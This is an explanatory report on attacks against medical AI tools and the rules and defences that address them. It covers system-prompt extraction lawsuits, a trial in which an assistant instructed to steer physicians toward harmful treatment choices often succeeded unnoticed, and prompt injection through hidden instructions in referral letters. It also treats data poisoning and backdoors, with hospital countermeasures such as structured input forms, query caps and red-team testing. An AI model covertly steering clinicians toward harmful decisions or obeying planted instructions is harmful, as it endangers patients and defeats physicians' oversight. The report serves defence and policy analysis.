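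In June the court paused the case for mediation, according to a later Doximity filing. On October 15 the companies reported a settlement in principle that covered both sides' claims (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). Five days later, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) confirmed that they had settled. OpenEvidence had settled its suit against Veracity Health a year earlier, and the terms were not immediately available (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*).

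The three suits therefore did not establish that any competitor extracted a system prompt, or whether doing so is legal. But at least one large medical AI company took the threat seriously enough to sue three times.

### Why an attack on a patient might go unrecorded

These cases came to light because someone wanted publicity or damages. If an attack harmed a patient, there might be nobody with such a motive to reveal it. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated attack of this kind in 2019, and the threat models that Rahi and colleagues reviewed in 2026 still relied mainly on laboratory work. It is hard to know how reassuring this is, because several things have to happen before such an injury is recorded.

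For an injury to be recorded as an attack, someone has to recognise it as more than the natural course of the illness, connect it with the AI's advice, discover that somebody had tampered with that advice, and report it. Suppose, with invented figures, that these steps happen 50%, 20%, 10% and 50% of the time. Multiplying these gives 0.5%, so only one injury in 200 would be recorded as an attack. The chance that none was on record would be 61% if there had been 100 such injuries, and below 1% if there had been 1,000. With figures like these, an empty record would be good evidence against a large wave of attacks but almost no evidence against a few dozen.

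The third step is probably the weakest. Ransomware attackers reveal the attack because they want to be paid. A manipulated chatbot gives bad advice, but chatbots also do that when nobody has tampered with them. The doctor who later treats the patient sees a bleeding ulcer or a late diagnosis, and may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

Even the company that runs the service may be unable to tell what happened. OpenEvidence had its own logs and a strong reason to study them, yet it wrote in its complaint that the full scope of what Pathway had obtained was unclear. This helped OpenEvidence as a plaintiff by leaving room for larger claims, but it may also be true, because users can hide behind false names and other people's internet connections. A company that finds signs of an attack on patients would have less reason to go public than one that wants to sue a rival.

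Companies can also overlook reports from outsiders. Mindgard says it warned Doctronic, whose support desk twice closed the report as resolved. A patient who complained of strange advice would have had less technical detail to offer and no journalist preparing to cover the problem.

An investigator who suspected an attack would need the full text given to the model, including any hidden instructions and documents, and the same version of the model. She could then run the conversation with and without the suspicious text, as Lee and colleagues did in their experiment. She would need to run each version many times, because a chatbot's answers vary. If the dangerous advice appeared in 19 of 20 runs with the text and in none of 20 without it, she could be fairly sure that the text caused it. She could not run this test if the service had kept only the patient's question and the final answer.

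## Do doctors notice when an AI assistant steers them wrong?

The usual safeguard against the risks of clinical AI is to have a doctor check its output, which works only if the doctor notices when the advice is wrong. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* calls for mandatory human checks in every clinical AI system, and *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* describes continuous supervision by physicians as essential. Utah had doctors review its first AI prescription renewals. A doctor who knows the right treatment can reject a wrong one, whether it comes from a poisoned model, a hidden instruction or an ordinary error. But the specialists who struggled to spot forged mammograms knew that some of the images were fake, and a doctor with a compromised assistant would have no such warning.

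### One model, two sets of instructions

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI assistant steers them wrong. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injury or illness. The physicians made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with help from a conversational AI model.

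For each targeted decision, experts agreed on a correct option and a harmful one. The researchers instructed the model to steer physicians towards the correct options in one condition (the aligned assistant) and towards the harmful ones in the other (the adversarial assistant). The physicians didn't know that the instructions differed. Each of them used both assistants, so differences in skill between two groups can't explain the result.

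| | Aligned assistant | Adversarial assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The percentages come from 2,485 decisions, about 11 per physician. After statistical adjustment, the adversarial assistant raised the rate of harmful decisions by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 43 to 51). Another 26% of decisions made with it were neither correct nor the harmful option.

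Some physicians probably resisted the harmful advice better than others, since 35 of the 225 avoided every harmful option. If each physician made five or six targeted decisions with the adversarial assistant, with a 49% chance of choosing a harmful option each time, only about six would have avoided them all by luck. The 35 may have been more sceptical or had easier cases. More clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians.

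Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 did report something unusual, but noticing it did not stop them from making a harmful decision. Only two physicians in the whole trial reported suspecting systematic steering, though some may have had doubts they didn't mention.

### How a real attack would compare

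The physicians worked on simulated cases, with no patient to examine and no colleagues or full records to consult. In a hospital, a nurse might question an order, a pharmacist might refuse a dose, or the patient's condition might show that the treatment was wrong. The 49% is therefore an estimate of how often physicians chose the harmful option, not of how often patients would be hurt. It also comes from a single specialty.

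The 47-point difference is between physicians' results with an assistant that steered them wrong and with one that steered them towards the right answer, so it doesn't measure how much worse they did than they would have done alone. Without any AI, neurocritical care specialists would presumably rarely choose harmful options, but they might also get fewer than 83% of decisions right.

The closest real-world equivalent would be an attacker who changes the system prompt of a hospital's AI assistant or hides an instruction in a patient's record that the model keeps following. The doctor would still see the usual interface and fluent answers. Poisoning the training data would be a weaker attack, since the model might repeat one false claim without steering the rest of the conversation toward a goal.

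A real attacker would also lack the list of harmful options that experts prepared for the trial, but someone promoting a drug wouldn't need one and would have good reason to leave all other advice unchanged. A doctor whose assistant is wrong in one conversation out of a hundred is much less likely to notice a pattern than the physicians in the trial were. The absence of colleagues in the trial also matters less for telemedicine, where one doctor may approve a chatbot's summary between two video calls.

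### Wrong advice that nobody argues for

Most other experiments tested how clinicians respond to ordinary errors. The researchers planted the mistakes, but the software presented them as fixed answers, with no attempt to persuade the clinician. Clinicians still often followed the wrong answers, a tendency known as automation bias.

Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes a study of about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants who judged why patients were struggling to breathe. Some saw predictions from a model deliberately biased, for instance, towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were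 wrong.

The third experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained serious errors in three of the cases. About 70% of participants chose to look at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

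| Task | Comparison | Score in the comparison | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | No AI | 73% | 61.7% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | Correct advice | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Six written cases, errors in three | Correct advice | 84.9% | 73.3% |

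The last row understates the effect of the errors, because the 73.3% covers all six cases and the advice was wrong in only three. The adjusted loss over the six was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three cases with errors, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on those. The course clearly did not fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped at all.

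These studies don't establish whether an assistant that steers doctors is more dangerous than one that is simply mistaken, because none of them tested both kinds of advice on the same cases. The mammogram results suggest that it may not be, since the least experienced readers lost about 60 points after a suggestion with no conversation, as much as the specialists in Barrit's trial lost after a persuasive one. However, the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

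### When doctors resisted

Doctors can also improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to make six difficult decisions about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI system advising them was known to do badly on complex cases. Physicians who saw its plain recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed it. The researchers think that weak advice prompted the physicians to reassess the patient. However, no assistant in this trial tried to talk the physicians out of their doubts.

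In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on the accuracy of 153 primary care doctors naming skin diseases from photographs. Without AI, the doctors' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much, though Xu and colleagues interpret the result as resilience.

In a trial in real clinics, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's text. But the trial was not designed to mislead them, so it can't show what they would have done with harmful advice.

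Studies differ on how much experience helps. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced readers were misled less often, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by nearly 37 points. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a much stronger effect in written breast-imaging cases. The odds of automation bias were about 91% lower at the higher of two training levels, but the study tested only about 20 trainees. Barrit's participants all worked in the same specialised field, so their expertise may have varied too little for an effect to show.

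### What helped, and by how much

The clearest benefit came from using software to check the AI's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three cases. One randomly assigned group also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

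That is roughly half of the 14 points that doctors lost to planted errors in the earlier ChatGPT trial, though the two trials used different models and participants. The design can't separate the effect of the traffic light from the effect of the general accuracy figure. It also favoured the raters, because the errors were in ChatGPT's advice rather than in a scan or referral letter that all four models would have read.

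A popular proposal is to have doctors decide before they see the AI's advice. Xu and colleagues measured the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right. Among doctors who got a language model's explanation, this share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. But after a second look at each case, final accuracy was about the same in either order. *AI Consilium* (2026) likewise reports that doctors in a trial diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

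A rule that doctors decide first is also easy to skip. The paper on that trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports that six of the 70 physicians did not follow the instructions on every case. All six were in the group told to form their own opinion first, and some pasted in the case without their answers. In a clinic, the rule is also weaker if the doctor forms that first opinion from a summary the assistant wrote.

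Showing the assistant's sources can make things worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians first answered dermatology questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician had been right at first and the system was wrong.

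| Physician's view of the cited passages | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| None supported the system's wrong answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These physicians had all committed to an answer first, and 15 of the 23 in the second row still abandoned it. The numbers are small, and the ratings may partly result from the decision rather than cause it, since a physician already persuaded by the system would be more inclined to see support in a passage. The passages were also genuine and at most looked relevant to the wrong answer. An attacker who plants a report in a hospital's reference library can write the false claim directly into it, so a doctor who checks the source would find exactly what the assistant described.

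Explanations of the model's reasoning helped little in the study of breathing problems, even though they sometimes highlighted body fat, which should have made a clinician suspicious. Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends running drills in which clinicians face deliberately wrong AI advice, and having them pause whenever AI advice conflicts with what they see at the bedside. Both are sensible, but the paper does not measure their effect. Doctors may also have a legal reason to defer to the software, since Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that they could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they overrule it.

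Pooling doctors' weak suspicions might help more than training each doctor to spot bad advice. In Barrit's trial, at least 49 of 225 physicians, or 22%, reported something unusual about the adversarial assistant. If doctors in a clinic did so independently at the same rate, there would be a 91% chance that at least one in a group of ten would report something. Busy doctors would probably report less than trial participants, and sound assistants also give odd answers, so someone would have to look for patterns in the reports.

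### Patients with no doctor in between

Xu and colleagues also tested 623 members of the public on telling melanomas from harmless moles. For each person, the AI was right on ten images and wrong on two. When a language model explained the AI's verdict, accuracy rose by 13.4 points on images where the verdict was right and fell by 21.1 points where it was wrong. Without an explanation, the rise was 8.6 points and the fall was 14.6.

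When the AI was right ten times out of twelve, people given the explanations gained 7.7 points overall. If the same effects held at other error rates, the explanations would do more harm than good once the AI was right less than about 61% of the time. An attacker who made every verdict wrong would leave users 21 points worse off than if they had relied on their own judgment. That would be a smaller loss than the specialists suffered in Barrit's trial, but the model in that trial could hold a conversation, and nobody has repeated the trial with patients.

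According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu thinks that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while other people can treat the explanation as part of the evidence. He wants health chatbots to admit when an answer is unreliable and to help patients prepare questions for a doctor. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, also suggests that software should ask users for their own guess first.

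These measures could reduce the harm from accidental errors, but an attacker who controls a chatbot's answers can also remove its expressions of doubt. A patient's best protection is therefore a check outside the conversation, such as asking a pharmacist before taking a new drug. This check fails when the advice gives the patient no reason to ask, such as when a chatbot wrongly tells someone to stay at home.

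## What must manufacturers and hospitals do about these attacks?

Doctors often miss manipulated advice, and patients have even less to check it against, so the companies that build these tools and the hospitals that buy them must provide much of the protection. As of December 2026, few legal duties specifically address attacks on AI, and the most specific ones do not apply yet.

| Rule | Legal force | Status |
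|---|---|---|
| US law on connected medical devices | Binding | In force since 2023 |
| US cybersecurity guidance for device makers | Advice | Final |
| US guidance on AI-enabled devices | Advice | Draft from January 2025 |
| US discussion paper on generative AI devices | None | Comments closed October 19, 2026 |
| EU medical device rules | Binding | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 15, for emergency triage tools | Binding | Applies from December 2, 2027 |
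| EU AI Act, Article 15, for medical devices | Binding | Applies from August 2, 2028 |

### United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act binds makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Before selling such a device, a maker must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the sale. It must also have processes that keep the device secure, and it must provide a list of the device's software components. A hospital can learn from the list that a product contains a particular public model, but not whether somebody edited that model's weights.

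The FDA's cybersecurity guidance describes the evidence the agency expects, such as a threat analysis and security test results. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that such guidance is not legally enforceable. However, a manufacturer that ignores it risks a slower review.

FDA dealt with AI more directly in January 2025, when it issued 67 pages of draft guidance (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). FDA lists data poisoning and model theft among the threats, and asks manufacturers to explain how their security tests fit the risks of their model. The draft also covers design, deployment and maintenance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). FDA received 48 public comments, and some commenters questioned whether the guidance should apply to every kind of AI or only to advanced types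 (Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*).

FDA had still not finalized the draft guidance in October 2026. It put the guidance on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026, then made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Many decision aids fall outside all of this because they are not legally devices. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* lists four conditions that software must meet to be exempt:

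1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement and does not issue commands.
4. It explains its basis clearly enough for the professional to review it independently.

A model that reads photographs of moles counts as a medical device. A tool that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's history may be exempt from regulation, but not if it also analyses laboratory signals to diagnose the infection. The conditions for exemption have little to do with how easy the software is to attack. For example, a language model that summarises referral letters for a doctor could be exempt, although anyone who writes a letter could hide instructions to the model in it.

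This exemption covers only advice to professionals, so it doesn't apply to a triage chatbot that advises patients directly. The chatbot may still fall outside the device rules if its maker doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment, because US device status depends on intended use. The maker of a general chatbot may therefore have no duties under device law even if people ask it about chest pain, while the maker of a triage tool running on the same model does have them.

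In January 2026, FDA loosened its reading of the exemption. The previous version counted automation bias and the urgency of a decision as reasons to regulate a tool, and the new one drops both, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). This change is hard to reconcile with Barrit's trial, in which physicians often followed a manipulated assistant, because the fourth condition relies on their independent review.

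In August, the FDA (2026) asked for views on generative AI devices. In its discussion paper, the agency suggests judging a device by the clinical importance of its task and by how independently the device acts. It also raises the question of monitoring the underlying foundation model, which another company may have built and may change. The paper is neither guidance nor policy (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

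American hospitals have a separate duty under HIPAA, the health privacy law, to protect electronic records from unauthorised reading or alteration. This duty covers forged scans, but HIPAA has no specific rule about chatbots that attackers have manipulated into giving bad advice.

British regulators were also still working on a framework for generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026).

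### European Union

The EU's AI Act is more specific. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, makers of "high-risk" systems must take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The list doesn't include prompt injection, but the article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its output. This seems to cover hidden instructions in a referral letter. It fits less well when a patient types hostile instructions into her own account, since she is an authorised user.

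Article 15 sets no numerical limits, such as how many altered scans a classifier may misread. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the wording and try to connect its legal terms with machine learning research. European standards bodies are meant to supply the detail, but their cybersecurity standard was available only as a draft in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). Once the EU officially adopts the standard, manufacturers who follow it will be presumed to comply.

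AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess the product, as they do for all but the simplest devices. Emergency triage software is high-risk whether or not it is a device. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) gives the European Commission's example of a tool that only ranks patients in an emergency department. Such a tool is still high-risk if a clinician reviews its rankings. The guidelines exclude appointment software from the category, but they are not binding.

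A triage tool that is also a medical device has to satisfy both the AI Act and the medical device rules. The two have different starting points, and Manis (2026), in *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l'intelligenza artificiale*, notes that the device rules depend entirely on the purpose the manufacturer declares. The manufacturer does not need two separate approvals, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act to direct it to the assessment procedure in the device rules.

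The same amendment delayed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. The delay is 16 months for emergency triage tools and 12 months for medical devices. Both deadlines appear to apply to a tool that belongs to both groups, so its maker would be safer planning for the earlier one.

The Commission may also reduce these duties before they take effect. By August 2, 2027, it has to specify where it will limit AI Act requirements because the device rules already give equal or better protection. Article 15 is among the articles it can limit. The device rules require makers to manage information security, but they date from 2017 and do not mention poisoned training data or adversarial examples. If the Commission treats them as equivalent to Article 15, it could drop much of that article's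 detail for medical devices.

Products already on sale get a further exemption. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A triage tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting Article 15. Its maker would have a reason to avoid major redesigns, including those that would make the tool harder to attack. Systems meant for public authorities must comply in 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, according to Soares (2026) in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*.

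Hospitals that only use a high-risk tool have lighter duties, such as assigning competent staff to oversee it. But a hospital that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to sort emergency patients can become the legal provider, with all of a manufacturer's obligations. If the chatbot company has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it doesn't have to give the new provider its documentation, so the hospital could be responsible for securing a model it knows very little about.

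### What a hospital can do when it buys a triage tool

Suppose a hospital wants a remote triage tool that reads patients' messages, photographs, scans and referral letters, decides how urgent each case is, and books appointments. The most practical list of protections comes from Goh and colleagues, who assign each one to the developer, the hospital's IT security staff, its clinical managers or its clinicians. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the list in real hospitals. The hospital also needs digitally signed images and a plan for withdrawing the tool, which the list does not include.

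**Records of origin** are the first defence against poisoned data and tampered model files. The developer documents where the training data and the original model came from and who has modified them. If it fine-tuned the model on hospital notes, for example, it records which computer systems and years the notes came from. The hospital's security staff check these records and test the model for known kinds of backdoor. Goh and colleagues recommend investigating a model that fails a late check after passing the earlier ones, since this pattern may point to a sophisticated attack. Accurate records don't guarantee good data, because a developer may truthfully report that it collected text from the web without knowing that some of it was planted.

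**Signed images** protect against forged lesions and faint added noise. The scanner computes a code from the image and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Changing one pixel makes the check fail. The DICOM format already supports such signatures, but hospitals seldom use them because everything between the scanner and the doctor's screen has to support them too. Old scanners can't sign images, somebody has to manage the keys, and the viewing software has to check the signatures. Ordinary compression also breaks a signature unless trusted software signs the new file, and staff who see many false alarms will start to ignore the warnings. Signing doesn't help if someone tampers with the picture before the device signs it, and it does little for a photograph from the patient's phone.

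**Separating untrusted text from instructions** is the main defence against prompt injection. Labelling the text as untrusted can't do this reliably on its own. In a stricter design, one model with no access to records or bookings reads the referral letter and fills in a form with fixed choices for age, symptoms, duration and current drugs. The program that decides what to do receives only the form, which has no field for a hidden command. An attacker can still lie about the facts, such as by writing that an hour of chest pain lasted a minute. The form also leaves out details that don't fit its fields, which could matter for a patient with an unusual illness.

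**Limits on what the tool may do** reduce the damage from almost any attack that gets through. Goh and colleagues give the example of an assistant that drafts discharge instructions and medication changes but can't update the drug list until a clinician approves. The triage tool might be allowed to move a patient up the queue but need a nurse's approval to send anyone home. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce this rule, as Doctronic says it does in Utah. Even with this limit, the nurse may approve a bad decision, and an attacker could mark hundreds of patients as urgent to make real emergencies wait.

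**Query caps** slow anyone copying the model, testing whose records trained it, or running up the hospital's computing bill. They also limit repeated attempts at manipulation. At the lowest success rate in the Cisco tests, cutting an attacker from 100 tries to five lowers the chance of at least one success from 89% to about 10%. Goh and colleagues suggest limiting requests per internet address. Limits per user account would probably suit a hospital better, because hundreds of its staff may share one address. A cap doesn't stop an attack that works on the first try, and an attacker with many accounts can get around it.

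**Attacking the tool before launch** shows whether the other protections work together. The hospital should use cases like those of its own patients and include control runs without the attack. If 300 attempts all fail, the testers can be fairly confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time, but a new method may succeed far more often. Testers are also unlikely to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The hospital has to repeat the tests when new methods appear and whenever the supplier changes the underlying model.

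**Monitoring** can catch attacks that the tests missed. Suppose the tool handles 500 patients a week and normally sends 100 of them to the emergency department. In most weeks, chance alone will put that number anywhere from about 82 to 118. If an attack downgraded 40 of these patients, the drop to 60 would stand out, but a drop of five would look like normal variation. To catch small attacks, a nurse could reassess a random sample of the patients told to stay at home. The hospital also needs full logs to reconstruct an attack, but these contain patients' private details, which makes them another target for thieves.

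**Being able to withdraw the tool** limits how long an attack can continue. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust. For this hospital, that means a switch its own staff can use without waiting for the supplier, enough nurses to answer the phones, and a list of recent patients to call back. Withdrawal can't undo harm already done. An attacker who wants to disrupt the hospital can also exploit it, because a few convincing signs of tampering may be enough to shut the service down. Staff should therefore be able to turn off one function, such as reading outside letters, and keep the rest running.

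### The argument about cost

Businesses and some lawyers argue that security duties can do more harm than good. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes only postponed the problem.

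Small manufacturers have the most reason to worry because much of the cost is fixed. If testing and documentation cost $300,000, a company with 300 hospital customers spends $1,000 per customer, while one with ten spends $30,000 per customer. The small company may give up, and patients in places with few doctors may lose a helpful tool. EU lawmakers partly accepted this argument, writing in the amendment that compliance had proved a heavier burden than expected.

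The reply is that if the small company is no longer required to test its tool and doesn't, either each of its ten customers must test it, without access to the training data and perhaps without the expertise, or nobody will. Delay also has drawbacks. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the new timetable gives companies an incentive to release their riskiest systems before the rules apply.

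Regulators can also reduce paperwork without dropping the protections. The EU amendment lets smaller firms use a simplified documentation form, which assessors must accept, and scale their quality management to their size. In the United States, FDA's final guidance of August 2025 lets a manufacturer agree with the agency in advance on certain future changes, according to National Law Review. This could speed up repairs to a model after an attack, if the agreement covers that kind of repair.

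The objection is strongest where a maker has to prove compliance with unfinished standards. It is much weaker for limits on what a tool may do, which a small company can meet with little more effort than leaving out a feature. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce itself supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. Under such a system, a small maker could reduce its burden by selling a tool that drafts a triage decision for a nurse instead of one that sends patients home by itself.
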